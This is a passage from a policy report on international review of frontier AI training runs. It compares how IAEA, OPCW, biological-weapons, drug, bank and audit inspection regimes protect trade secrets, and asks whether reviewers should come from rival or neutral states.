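Both statements also cover only the leaks that somebody noticed. Suppose inspectors had passed on secrets twenty times, and each leak had a one-in-ten chance of being discovered. The chance that none would be discovered is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so a clean record would be unlikely but not very surprising. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true figure may be lower because leaks from an inspector's memory are hard to trace. If a foreign plant suddenly improves its centrifuges, its engineers may have worked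 out the improvement themselves, hired a competitor's employee or received help from a spy. Nothing would show that the improvement came from an inspector instead.

Leaked training methods would be even harder to trace. An expert can compare a centrifuge's parts with a stolen drawing, but a rival could apply a one-sentence training method in its own data centre and never publish it. A clean record at the IAEA therefore gives a developer some reassurance about how inspectors behave, but much less about what would happen if they were shown something easier to steal.

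### Counting and understanding

The stronger explanation for the IAEA's record may be that its inspectors rarely need the secrets. Under paragraph 30 of the 1972 model, their technical conclusion states how much material is unaccounted for in each area, with the margin of error. The IAEA has since added many other methods, but it told its Board that accountancy would remain at the core of safeguards (IAEA, 2014).

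Inspectors learn something about how a plant works, because the operator must describe its layout, its important equipment and the flow of material through it. Inspectors use this information to decide where to measure, and they do not have to judge how well the centrifuges are designed.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools and discusses three in detail. A database of public information about AI developers is the most feasible, since anyone could build it without permission. Voluntary reporting by developers comes next. The third is modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit. Data-centre operators would give a central authority a confidential list of their chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems.

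Krawec rates the hardware list as the least feasible of the three tools because no authority exists to demand it. States would remove that obstacle by creating a reviewing body, but reviewers still could not use any of the three tools to find out how a model learns. A hardware list would help them check the first row of the example dossier but would help little with the row on architecture.

The table applies nuclear practice to the whole dossier. The judgements are rough.

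| Dossier item | Nearest nuclear practice | How far it would protect the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count and compute | Itemised lists, checked by counting | Well, if reviewers report only whether the claim holds |
| Architecture | Reading design information on the state's premises | Poorly, since reviewers must understand what they read |
| Data mixture | Random samples | Partly; samples may reveal hazardous text but also hint at the recipe |
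| Training environments | Random samples | Fairly well, since most tasks stay unread |
| Capability forecast | None | Not at all |
| Safety test plan | None | Not at all |
| Security plan | Reading on the premises | Partly; it stops copying but not memory |
| Access to checkpoints | Measurement on site | Fairly well, if the weights never leave the developer |

Sampling deserves more attention in discussions of AI review. The IAEA checks randomly chosen items so that it need not measure everything. As of 1983, it aimed for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a significant diversion through accountancy. The developer in the example has 4,000 practice tasks. If 40 of them taught something forbidden, reviewers who read 290 tasks chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the other 3,710 tasks would stay secret. This works only if reviewers can recognise a forbidden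 task by reading it and the developer cannot hide tasks from the list.

The architecture row is harder because no physical law connects the computing power that enters a training run with the abilities of the model that comes out. Uranium does not appear or vanish inside a centrifuge, so inspectors can tell whether any is missing by measuring what crosses the boundary around it. If the unpublished change doubles what the developer gets from each chip, reviewers kept outside such a boundary cannot see why the capability forecast is wrong. They could wait and test the finished model, but by then the run they were supposed to approve would be over.

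The IAEA's history suggests that narrowing the purpose of a review can reduce how much reviewers need to understand. Article XII.A.1 of the Statute gives the Agency something close to a licensing power over the projects it safeguards. The Agency may examine the design of a reactor or other facility and approve it, but only to ensure that the facility will not serve a military purpose, meets health and safety standards, and allows effective safeguards. Paragraph 30 of the 1968 rules is narrower. It has the Agency review a design for the "sole purpose" of satisfying itself that it will be able to apply safeguards there, so its reviewers do not have to decide whether the reactor is a good one.

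A reviewing body could narrow its question in the same way. It could ask whether reviewers will be able to confirm the computing power used, test checkpoints at agreed stages, and have the run stopped if a test goes badly, rather than whether an unfamiliar architecture will produce a dangerous model. Most of this requires facts about the data centre and the test schedule, so the developer could keep an unpublished change to the architecture secret.

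The drawback is that reviewers would learn about a dangerous ability only when it appeared in a checkpoint, not before the run began. With four checkpoints in a hundred days, or one about every 25 days, a model could have a new ability for more than three weeks before anyone outside the developer tested for it.

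## Why did chemical firms accept inspection when biotechnology firms resisted it?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, brought international inspectors into ordinary commercial plants. The big American chemical manufacturers supported it. So did the two main associations of American drug and biotechnology companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. But both associations opposed routine visits under a planned agreement on biological weapons. The United States rejected that agreement in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose business secrets.

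The main difference was what inspectors would have to examine. A chemical inspector can often test for a listed substance without learning how a company makes its products, while a biological inspector may have to examine the company's secret itself. The two agreements protected secrets in nearly the same way, and the drug companies did not object to all inspection.

### The Confidentiality Annex

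Many ingredients of chemical weapons have everyday uses, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has to inspect companies that make lawful products. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, gives the example of a solvent in ballpoint ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in one step. The study warned that the inspection teams would include people from America's political adversaries and economic competitors.

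The chemical treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* treats information as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General thinks a leak could do damage. Staff may see it only if they need it for their work, and each job description sets out how much access the job requires. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant may stay locked up at that plant.

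The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (1997) set up a classification system. Officials decide how sensitive an item is by considering how much harm its disclosure could do, including to a company, and how much selective advantage it could give someone else (OPCW, *Confidentiality Supplement*, 2008). The second factor would cover the developer's chip efficiency in the example dossier.

Unlike the IAEA's designation procedure, the Annex also covers headquarters staff. The OPCW must notify a state at least thirty days before clearing any employee to see confidential information about activities there. State A would therefore learn that an official from State B was about to read its files. It could complain, but the Annex gives it no veto.

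Each employee signs a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards. The Annex also forbids staff to disclose secrets after they leave, with no time limit. If someone breaks these rules, the Director-General must investigate and punish them. In serious cases, the Director-General may also waive the person's immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW.

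A company injured by a leak gets much less, because the Annex doesn't provide for compensation and exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. American chemical companies wanted their own government to pay for damage done by inspectors, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the government would have to accept that liability voluntarily. An AI developer would probably want liability for leaks settled before handing over a dossier.

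The OPCW also routinely shares each member state's declarations with the others so that they can judge compliance for themselves. A reviewing body could not share the dossier this way, because B would then receive the architecture even if no reviewer leaked it.

### A challenge inspection

Most of the OPCW's visits are routine inspections of declared sites. But a member state that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure:

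1. The accusing state names the site and explains its suspicion. The Director-General picks a small team, which may not include citizens of the accusing state or the accused one.
2. The accused state learns the location at least twelve hours before the team is due to arrive in the country.
3. The two sides settle the perimeter. The accuser proposes a line at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state may propose another, but it must enclose the whole area inside the first. If the state and the team still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's line stands.
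4. Meanwhile, inspectors watch the exits. They may photograph traffic and inspect departing vehicles, but they may not search people or their private cars.
5. Site staff brief the team and point out what is sensitive. The team writes a plan, and the two sides negotiate access to each building. The inspected state must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
6. Before inspectors enter, staff may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present.
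7. Where there are many buildings, staff may ask the team to choose a set number of them to enter. This is called random selective access. In exceptional cases, the state may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

An inspected state that does not let inspectors see something must make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion another way. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not invoke its right to protect secrets to hide a violation. The inspectors also report how much access they had and whether it was enough, so a state that refuses too much risks an unfavorable report.

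Even if the accuser's citizens are excluded from the inspection team, the accuser can send an observer. The observer may contact the accuser's embassy throughout the inspection, and the team must keep the observer informed. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees, but if B accused A, A would still have to deal with an official openly working for B.

By 2021 no state had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work against a government hiding violations. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) argues that states have avoided requesting one when the suspected state had a powerful ally. It suggests that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

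Some of the seven steps would suit a data centre, where staff could cover equipment and let inspectors choose which halls to enter. But logging off the computers would hide much of the evidence inspectors need, which in a chemical plant is usually in the pipes and tanks. The long wait for access would also do more harm than at a chemical plant, where a chemical may leave traces on a wall, because a developer with more than four days' warning could delete files or move them to another site.

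### What the chemical companies did

After the First World War, part of the American chemical industry lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. The industry's view changed because of the Vietnam War, when companies learned from public anger over napalm and Agent Orange how much military work could damage their reputations. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of the country's production capacity, began supporting a ban in 1978. By then American companies no longer made chemical weapons, and the association preferred to help write the treaty rather than have one imposed on it.

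Chemical companies took part in the treaty negotiations for years. In 1989 about 400 delegates met in Canberra, including diplomats and representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. The meeting led to an industry forum that met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, and the Office of Technology Assessment credits it with several of the treaty's protections for secrets.

In June 1991 the industry even asked for more inspections. The draft treaty mainly covered plants making dual-use chemicals, most of which were in Western countries. The companies proposed random inspections of any plant capable of making weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden over more countries. In return, they wanted procedures that protected their business interests. The negotiators widened the treaty's coverage, but by less than the industry had asked, partly because the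 US government had begun to worry about inspections of its own military sites.

Governments and companies also rehearsed inspections. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reported mock inspections in six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union. *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991) drew on more than forty national trials at military and civilian sites, and described Soviet delegations' visits to Akzo and DuPont plants in the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*, the Chemical Manufacturers Association ran seven full trial inspections to test the protections. The Federation's article, which argued for ratification, judged those protections strong.

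The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious, but it concluded that companies could manage the risk of espionage if they prepared well. It also pointed out that spies have many other ways to steal secrets, so inspections might increase the risk only slightly. That argument is weaker for an AI developer with good security.

### The failure of the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. Under the draft, states would declare facilities that could serve either peaceful or military purposes, and other states could request an investigation if they suspected a violation. Inspectors would also visit without any accusation, either to check declared facilities or to clear up questions about a declaration.

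The drug industry accepted the first two parts and rejected the visits. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), written jointly by industry representatives and arms-control experts, sets out the industry's position. The industry thought the visits did too little good to justify the risk to confidential information and companies' reputations, while the arms-control experts considered them essential.

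Both groups wanted managed access during every visit, under rules almost identical to the chemical treaty's. They also agreed that the manager of a private site, rather than the US government, should decide what inspectors could see, because the manager knows which information is secret. According to a 1999 US bill summarised in the same article, losing a single bacterial strain during an inspection could cost a company billions of dollars.

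The United States tested the idea at a government-owned facility. Douglas Brown, a Commerce Department official, lists three findings in his slides, *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol* (2021). The visitors picked up "limited proprietary information". They found it almost impossible to rule out past, present or future weapons work there. When staff denied them access, the visitors became more suspicious, even though staff offered alternatives.

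The third finding is the most worrying for AI review, because managed access depends on alternatives that satisfy the inspectors. But this was a single trial, and the account comes from a government that opposed the protocol. It is also unclear whether "limited" means that the protections worked or that secrets got out despite them.

In July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported using the chairman's draft as the basis for a final agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. On 25 July, the American negotiator Donald Mahley said the United States could not support the draft, even with changes.

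Mahley argued in a 2001 speech (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*) that a biological plant's secrets are varied and often look innocent. A plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. A company would have to hide a great deal and still could not be sure what inspectors had inferred. Hiding so much might also make the company look guilty, and a competitor could exploit that suspicion.

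Business secrecy was only one of Mahley's objections, and probably not the decisive one. He said the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. If so, perfect protection for trade secrets would not have saved the protocol. He also wanted to protect America's large biodefence programme and rejected demands from some other states to abolish export controls. Those demands might have blocked an agreement even if the United States had stayed.

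Governments may also find it convenient to stress companies' secrets when they are more worried about their own. In the chemical talks, American negotiators often spoke of protecting industry, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that military and intelligence secrets were a much greater problem.

Supporters of the protocol disputed the claim that visits would be useless. An article from the Arms Control Association cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA deputy director for intelligence, who argued that a government would ideally hide a weapons programme in a commercial plant. The risk of a visit would push the programme into secret facilities, which are harder to run and supply. Visits could therefore be useful even if inspectors never found a weapon. Some industry experts also believed that monitoring could be effective without exposing trade secrets, and CSIS, a Washington research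 centre, worked with others to plan trial inspections to test this (CSIS, 2004).

### Is AI more like chemistry or biology?

A chemical company's secret is often its method, such as its choice of catalyst or reaction temperature, and inspectors can test for listed chemicals without learning it. In biotechnology, the bacterial strain that inspectors need to examine may itself be the company's most valuable secret.

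Reviewers could check some of the information in the example dossier without learning the developer's secrets, but not all of it. They can count chips without learning how the developer trains its models, much as a chemical inspector can test for a banned substance without learning the recipe. The unpublished architectural change is more like a biotechnology firm's strain, because examining it would reveal the secret. The same is true of the data mixture if reviewers need the exact proportions, though they could look for data on pathogens without them. Checkpoints fall in between, since reviewers could test them on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

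The second difference is how much inspectors can learn in a short visit. Chemical weapons ingredients require recognisable equipment, and the treaty sets quantities above which inspections begin. Quantities mean much less in biology. Brown's slides give the weight of an *E. coli* bacterium as a trillionth of a gram and say that it can divide every fifteen minutes. At that rate, with unlimited food and space, one cell would become a kilogram in about twelve and a half hours. Inspectors therefore learn little from finding a nearly empty freezer. Mahley also put the number of relevant American facilities in the thousands or tens of thousands, and said that the list kept changing.

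On this point, frontier training looks more like chemistry. The run in the example needs 500,000 chips for 100 days, which would be much harder to hide than a biological sample in a freezer. Reviewers could check the chip count in a short visit.

But they could not verify the capability forecast or the safety test plan that way, because both concern things that have not happened yet. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI inspectors would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than determining whether a substance is present. They also note that the 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work, whereas AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that its rules would need constant revision.

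The third difference is how much companies helped write the rules. Both industries proposed protections, but drug companies never accepted routine visits, which the protocol's supporters considered essential. Chemical companies accepted routine inspection and then worked on making it tolerable. Their cooperation probably helped the treaty succeed, but they cooperated partly because they wanted to repair their reputations and the treaty banned weapons they no longer made.

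AI developers would have more to lose, since a reviewing body could block the product their business depends on. They should still help write the rules, because they know best which details would help a competitor. But they would also have a reason to label inconvenient evidence as secret, so they should not have the final say over what reviewers see, which the drug industry wanted its site managers to have.

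Developers and governments could copy the chemical industry's rehearsals before agreeing on any treaty. A developer could prepare a dossier for an old model whose secrets no longer matter, and reviewers from several countries could examine it under the proposed restrictions. Afterwards, engineers who had not seen the dossier could question the reviewers and try to reconstruct the training method from what the reviewers remembered. The reviewers would also say whether they had seen enough to approve the run. Both checks seem worthwhile because visitors in the American biological trial learned some secrets and still left unsatisfied.

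## How do drug, bank and audit regulators share company secrets across borders?

Drug, bank and audit regulators oversee companies that work in many countries, but they have no international inspectorate like those of the IAEA and the OPCW. Each national regulator keeps its own legal powers and shares a company's secrets only with foreign counterparts it trusts to protect them, usually after checking the other country's confidentiality law.

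Allied countries' regulators share company secrets fairly well, but the United States and China argued for more than a decade over whether American inspectors could examine Chinese audit firms. China agreed to the inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of Chinese companies.

### Drug factories

Drug regulators inspect the factories that make medicines, and their reports can contain trade secrets about manufacturing. If every country that buys a drug sends its own inspectors, they repeat one another's work, so regulators have good reason to exchange reports.

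For years, European regulators sent complete reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while the FDA removed trade secrets from the reports it sent back, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Another Brick in the Wall*. The two sides had confidentiality arrangements from 2003, but the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that these did not allow a complete exchange. European officials could not learn enough from the redacted reports to decide whether to act against an American factory, and both sides kept duplicating inspections.

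In 2012, Congress passed section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA give certain trade secrets to foreign governments. The text, reproduced in Justia's *Sec. 379*, sets two main conditions. The US health secretary must certify that the foreign government has the legal authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and may delegate that decision only to the head of the FDA. The foreign government must also promise in writing not to disclose the information unless the company that owns it agrees in writing or the secretary invokes an exception.

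The FDA and the EU took another five years to use this power. In August 2017 they signed a commitment that let the FDA send full inspection reports, including trade secrets, to the European Commission and the EU's drug regulator (European Medicines Agency, *Strengthening EU-US cooperation in medicine inspections*, 2017). The head of the FDA certified both EU bodies.

*EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) reports that the FDA clarified it needed a separate confidentiality agreement with each EU country before it could share unredacted reports there. Malta's regulator has one, for example. An authority with its own agreement could therefore read the full report on an American factory, while a neighbouring authority still waiting for one could get only the redacted version.

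Under a mutual recognition agreement, the US and the EU rely on each other's factory inspections instead of repeating them. The FDA separately assessed how well each European inspectorate worked before agreeing to rely on its inspections. It had recognised eight of the 28 national authorities in time for the November 2017 deadline, according to Pink Sheet's *EU, US Commit To Sharing Full Inspection Reports* (2017).

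AI review would likewise need separate tests for secrecy and competence. The neutral state C might pass the secrecy test but fail the competence test because it lacks experts. State B has plenty of experts, but A would be unlikely to certify that B's government could be trusted with A's secrets.

If A followed the FDA's practice, it would send C the full dossier and B a redacted one. But B would want the review mainly to find out whether A's training run was dangerous. Like the European regulators before 2017, B would have a report that leaves out what it needs to reach a decision.

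### Banks

A large bank may operate in dozens of countries, with a different supervisor in each. These supervisors exchange information about the bank in a group called a supervisory college. Before supervisors from outside the EU can take part in a college led by an EU supervisor, the European Banking Authority (EBA) judges whether their secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's own. The EBA's *Recommendation on the equivalence of confidentiality regimes* cites Article 116(6) of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive as the basis for this test.

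The test also applies outside the colleges. EU law often requires a foreign supervisor to have an equivalent secrecy regime before a European supervisor may share confidential information with it, as the EBA (2025) explains. The EBA compares legal texts, and its guidelines list the provisions of foreign law that it has found equivalent to European ones.

In December 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) updated its list of authorities whose secrecy regimes it considers equivalent to EU standards. Those listed now include authorities in Australia, China, Montenegro, Peru, Serbia and the UK. China's place on the list suggests that the United States and China could probably agree on the wording of a secrecy law for AI reviewers. However, equivalence does not guarantee an authority a place in a supervisory college. A&O Shearman's *EBA updates guidelines on the equivalence of confidentiality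 regimes* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not settle who takes part or whether the supervisors also need a cooperation agreement.

A comparison of laws also misses the danger that would worry state A most. Secrecy laws mainly deal with officials who leak to outsiders.

Britain's drug regulator gave the FDA a commitment "not to publicly disclose" what it receives. That wording, from the commitment's title in the FDA's *The United Kingdom Medicines and Healthcare Products Regulatory Agency*, would do little to stop a government from quietly using what its own regulator had learned. Bank supervisors can tolerate this gap more easily than an AI review body could, because a foreign government usually gains much less from learning about one bank's bad loans than it would from learning a better way to train AI models.

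### Years of refusal in China

Companies that sell shares in the United States must have their accounts audited, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors. Its inspectors read the auditors' work papers, which record the evidence behind each audit. These papers can contain a company's confidential information and, in China, material that the government considers a state secret.

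By August 2022, more than 50 jurisdictions complied with the PCAOB's inspection requirements, and only mainland China and Hong Kong did not, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fact sheet *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission issued rules limiting American regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). By the end of 2021 the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, had never completed a full inspection of a mainland firm, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable for audit investigations*. The Chinese regulator, however, said in an August 2020 statement summarised by CCAS, an Indian research centre, that it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019.

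Both accounts may be accurate, because the two governments were also arguing about who would control an inspection. China's rules had called for Chinese authorities to do most of the on-site work and foreign regulators to rely on the results. Drug regulators in Europe and the United States rely on each other's inspections in a similar way, but the PCAOB insisted on choosing the cases and reading the papers itself. If A's own regulator offered to review the example dossier and send B a certificate, B would probably object for the same reason.

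### The delisting law

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 originally required the PCAOB to determine each year whether a foreign government was preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. After three such findings in a row, the SEC would ban trading in shares of companies that used those firms.

The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It named 35 audit firms on the mainland and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *SEC finalizes Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act rules*. Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022) reported that 15 of the firms audited more than 160 public companies, which were worth a combined total of about $1.5 trillion and could have faced a ban in 2024.

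The ban would have punished companies for their government's refusal, but it would have hurt the government too. The law also made the threat credible by fixing the penalty and the timetable in advance, so the PCAOB only had to report whether it had full access.

### The agreement and the Hong Kong inspections

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) lists three terms. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Its staff could view complete work papers and keep information as needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

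The two governments did not publish the agreement, and they described it differently. The Americans stressed that China could not withhold or redact anything in the audit papers, and that the PCAOB could pass information to the SEC. China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement* reports that the Chinese regulator stressed reciprocity and said its officials would take part in interviews. The two descriptions are compatible, because American inspectors could see everything they asked for while Chinese officials kept track of what they saw.

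The PCAOB (2022) described how it tested the agreement that autumn:

1. It chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and told neither the firms nor the Chinese authorities until after the signing.
2. It looked for the kinds of audit that China had previously kept from it, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. It started with five audits and later added three, partly because of what the firms disclosed during the inspection.
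3. More than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, read thousands of pages and interviewed the auditors.
4. Chinese authorities handed over the documents that the inspectors wanted to keep in two batches, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end.
5. For its separate investigations, the PCAOB gave the Chinese regulator a list of witnesses in August and finished taking their testimony on 11 November.

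Some material had tighter rules. Davis Polk expected inspectors to have "view only" access to restricted data, such as information that identifies individuals, meaning they could read it but not take it away. Requests for documents also went through the Chinese regulator, so China knew what the Americans had asked for.

The PCAOB reported that China had provided everything on time and without redactions. On 15 December 2022 it withdrew its findings of obstruction, which removed the immediate threat of a trading ban.

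The PCAOB needed nine weeks to examine eight audits, in a field with established standards and experienced inspectors. That is about twice as long as the thirty days after which a training run counts as approved under the *Tentative Draft*. Reviewers of an unfamiliar AI architecture could easily need longer.

### What the inspectors found

Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week that seven of the eight audits had "unacceptable rates" of deficiencies. The PCAOB's chair said such high rates were not unexpected in a first inspection and matched what its staff had found in other countries.

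These results are some evidence that the access was real, since inspectors who saw only what China wanted them to see would probably have found fewer faults. They do not show that seven-eighths of all Chinese audits were bad, because the PCAOB picked risky and sensitive cases. They also do not show whether the view-only rule protected any secrets, because the PCAOB was measuring audit quality. The PCAOB was also judging the success of an agreement it had negotiated itself.

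Inspectors with complete access to the work papers could still miss sensitive documents, because a company might never have given them to its auditor. Davis Polk expected Chinese companies to help decide whether the information they gave their auditors contained state secrets.

An AI developer could likewise leave an unpublished architectural change out of the example dossier when writing it, and a rule against redacting the dossier would not reveal the omission. Reviewers would need to gather some evidence themselves, such as by measuring the chips or testing a checkpoint.

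### The position in 2026

The agreement has lasted four years, though American officials still have doubts about it. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said new members of the PCAOB's board would look into suspicions that China was gaming the arrangement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

In October Demetrios Logothetis became the first PCAOB chairman to visit mainland China. During the four-day trip he watched his staff inspect audit firms in Shanghai and met the head of the Chinese securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side had again refused to lower its inspection standards in China.

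The United States and China, though rivals, have kept their inspection system working, and inspectors now operate on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong. The PCAOB has also kept its leverage. It said in 2022 it could issue a new finding whenever China obstructed it, without waiting for the next annual review.

### What a body spanning the United States and China would lack

The audit agreement depended on Chinese companies wanting access to American investors, which the United States could take away by itself. An AI reviewing body could only withhold its consent to a training run, and a state with its own chips and developers could ignore the refusal. The other members would then have to impose a further penalty, such as refusing to sell chips, which would work only on a state that still needed to buy them.

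A treaty could still copy the delisting law's approach. Reviewers would report whether they had received complete access, and if they had not, a penalty fixed in advance would follow. Members would not have to argue about punishment in each case, but they would still have to enforce the penalty against a powerful state.

The United States and China might both need AI review more than they needed audit inspections, since each would want to know whether the other was training something dangerous. Drug regulators also need each other's reports, but their governments are not usually trying to copy the drugs. In AI review, the rivalry that made each state want to see the other's dossier would also make it more tempted to copy the contents.

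Rival governments could adopt equivalent secrecy laws, at least on paper, much more easily than they could certify each other's "demonstrated ability" to keep secrets, which the FDA requires. The EBA's finding on China suggests that equivalent laws are the easier condition to meet. Certification would be harder because neither government could easily show that it had never used what a reviewer told it.

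The biggest loss would be control over where information goes next. Apart from the exception, section 708(c) requires a foreign regulator to get the company's permission before disclosing a trade secret. The audit agreement was looser, but it at least named the SEC as a recipient in advance. Under both arrangements, information has to pass from one regulator to another, so somebody can refuse to send it. In a shared reviewing body, reviewers from A and B would be colleagues, so A's dossier could reach B's citizen without being sent to another regulator.

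The body could restore part of that control by leaving each dossier with the developer or its national regulator, as the IAEA can do with sensitive designs. A's regulator would then know who had read each page and could object before anyone moved a copy.

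## Should reviewers come from neutral states or from the leading AI powers?

A's regulator could record who had read each page of the dossier, but keeping anyone who might report to B off the review team would be safer. A reviewing body could choose its teams by nationality in at least six ways. The precedents suggest that reviewers from rival states should check whatever they can count or measure, while reviewers from neutral states read the secret documents. But few neutral experts may be able to judge a frontier training plan, and B would have to trust their assessment.

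| Staffing rule | Precedent | Who would read A's dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals inspect each other | American and Soviet missile inspectors | B's reviewers |
| Paired neighbours inspect each other through a joint agency | Argentina and Brazil | B's reviewers, with an outside inspector beside them |
| Neutrals only | The armistice commission in Korea | C's reviewers |
| The host state may refuse named people | IAEA designation | Whomever A accepts |
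| No nationals of rivals | Chemical challenge inspections | C's reviewers, and perhaps those of A's allies |
| Only nationals of states that already hold the secret | Roughly, the American and Soviet missile inspectors | Perhaps nobody, if the secret is new |

### Rivals at the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes how this worked. American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and Soviet inspectors went to a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. They watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter, but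 they could not enter the plants.

The Votkinsk plant still assembled the SS-25, a lawful missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors had to tell the two apart without studying the SS-25's design. The negotiators found they could use the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors could weigh and measure large rail cars leaving the plant, and scan the missile inside its canister. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile at random and look into the open canister.

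Moscow could tolerate American inspectors who had an interest in Soviet secrets because they stayed outside and measured what both governments had agreed to measure. According to Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the officers of the American inspection agency had been military attachés, foreign area officers or weapons specialists. An attaché's ordinary work includes reporting on foreign armed forces.

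The Soviet Union also had its own inspectors in Utah. FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* records that each side's treatment of the other's inspectors was a significant issue from the first weeks. A joint commission in Geneva handled disputes, and the two plants were major topics during its first 18 months, according to FAS. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency later told The Moscow Times (2012) that "growing trust" had helped the two countries keep dismantling weapons, though the agency is not a disinterested judge of such work.

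Rivals could check some of the example dossier in the same way. Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. They think this could begin immediately. Harack and colleagues expect that a person walking through a data centre would learn little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected. B's reviewers could therefore count A's chips. Somebody else should compare the count with the developer's compute figure, so that B does not learn how efficiently the developer uses its chips.

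A reviewer can't check the architecture with a simple measurement like the 20-centimetre difference between the missiles. B's reviewer would have to read the architecture itself, and no physical barrier could stop the reviewer from learning the secret.

### Neighbours

Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine nuclear plants and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones through a joint agency in Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). ABACC says this keeps the results impartial. The IAEA also takes part in the inspections. The system covers 51 facilities in Argentina and 26 in Brazil, and five of these are enrichment plants. ABACC still recruits inspectors from both countries. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists courses for Brazilian and Argentine inspectors, and the agency has since trained ten new Argentines.

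Pairing gives each country something to lose. If Brazilian inspectors misused what they saw, Argentina could restrict the next visit or retaliate in Brazil. Pairing also risks collusion, since the two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA's presence makes that harder.

A and B could set up a similar agency for AI, in which each state's reviewers would read the other's dossiers. B would learn more than A if A's methods were better. The threat of retaliation would deter only the leaks that A noticed, and leaked training methods are hard to trace. A and B might also collude to make approval easy for both, while other states shared the risk from their models. An outside reviewer would therefore need access to the same evidence, which brings back the problem of whom to trust with it.

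Harack and colleagues mention a wider form of the same idea, in which groups of experts from member states inspect one another's compliance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, works this way. A larger group would make collusion harder but would send the inspected state's secrets to more governments.

### The neutral commission in Korea

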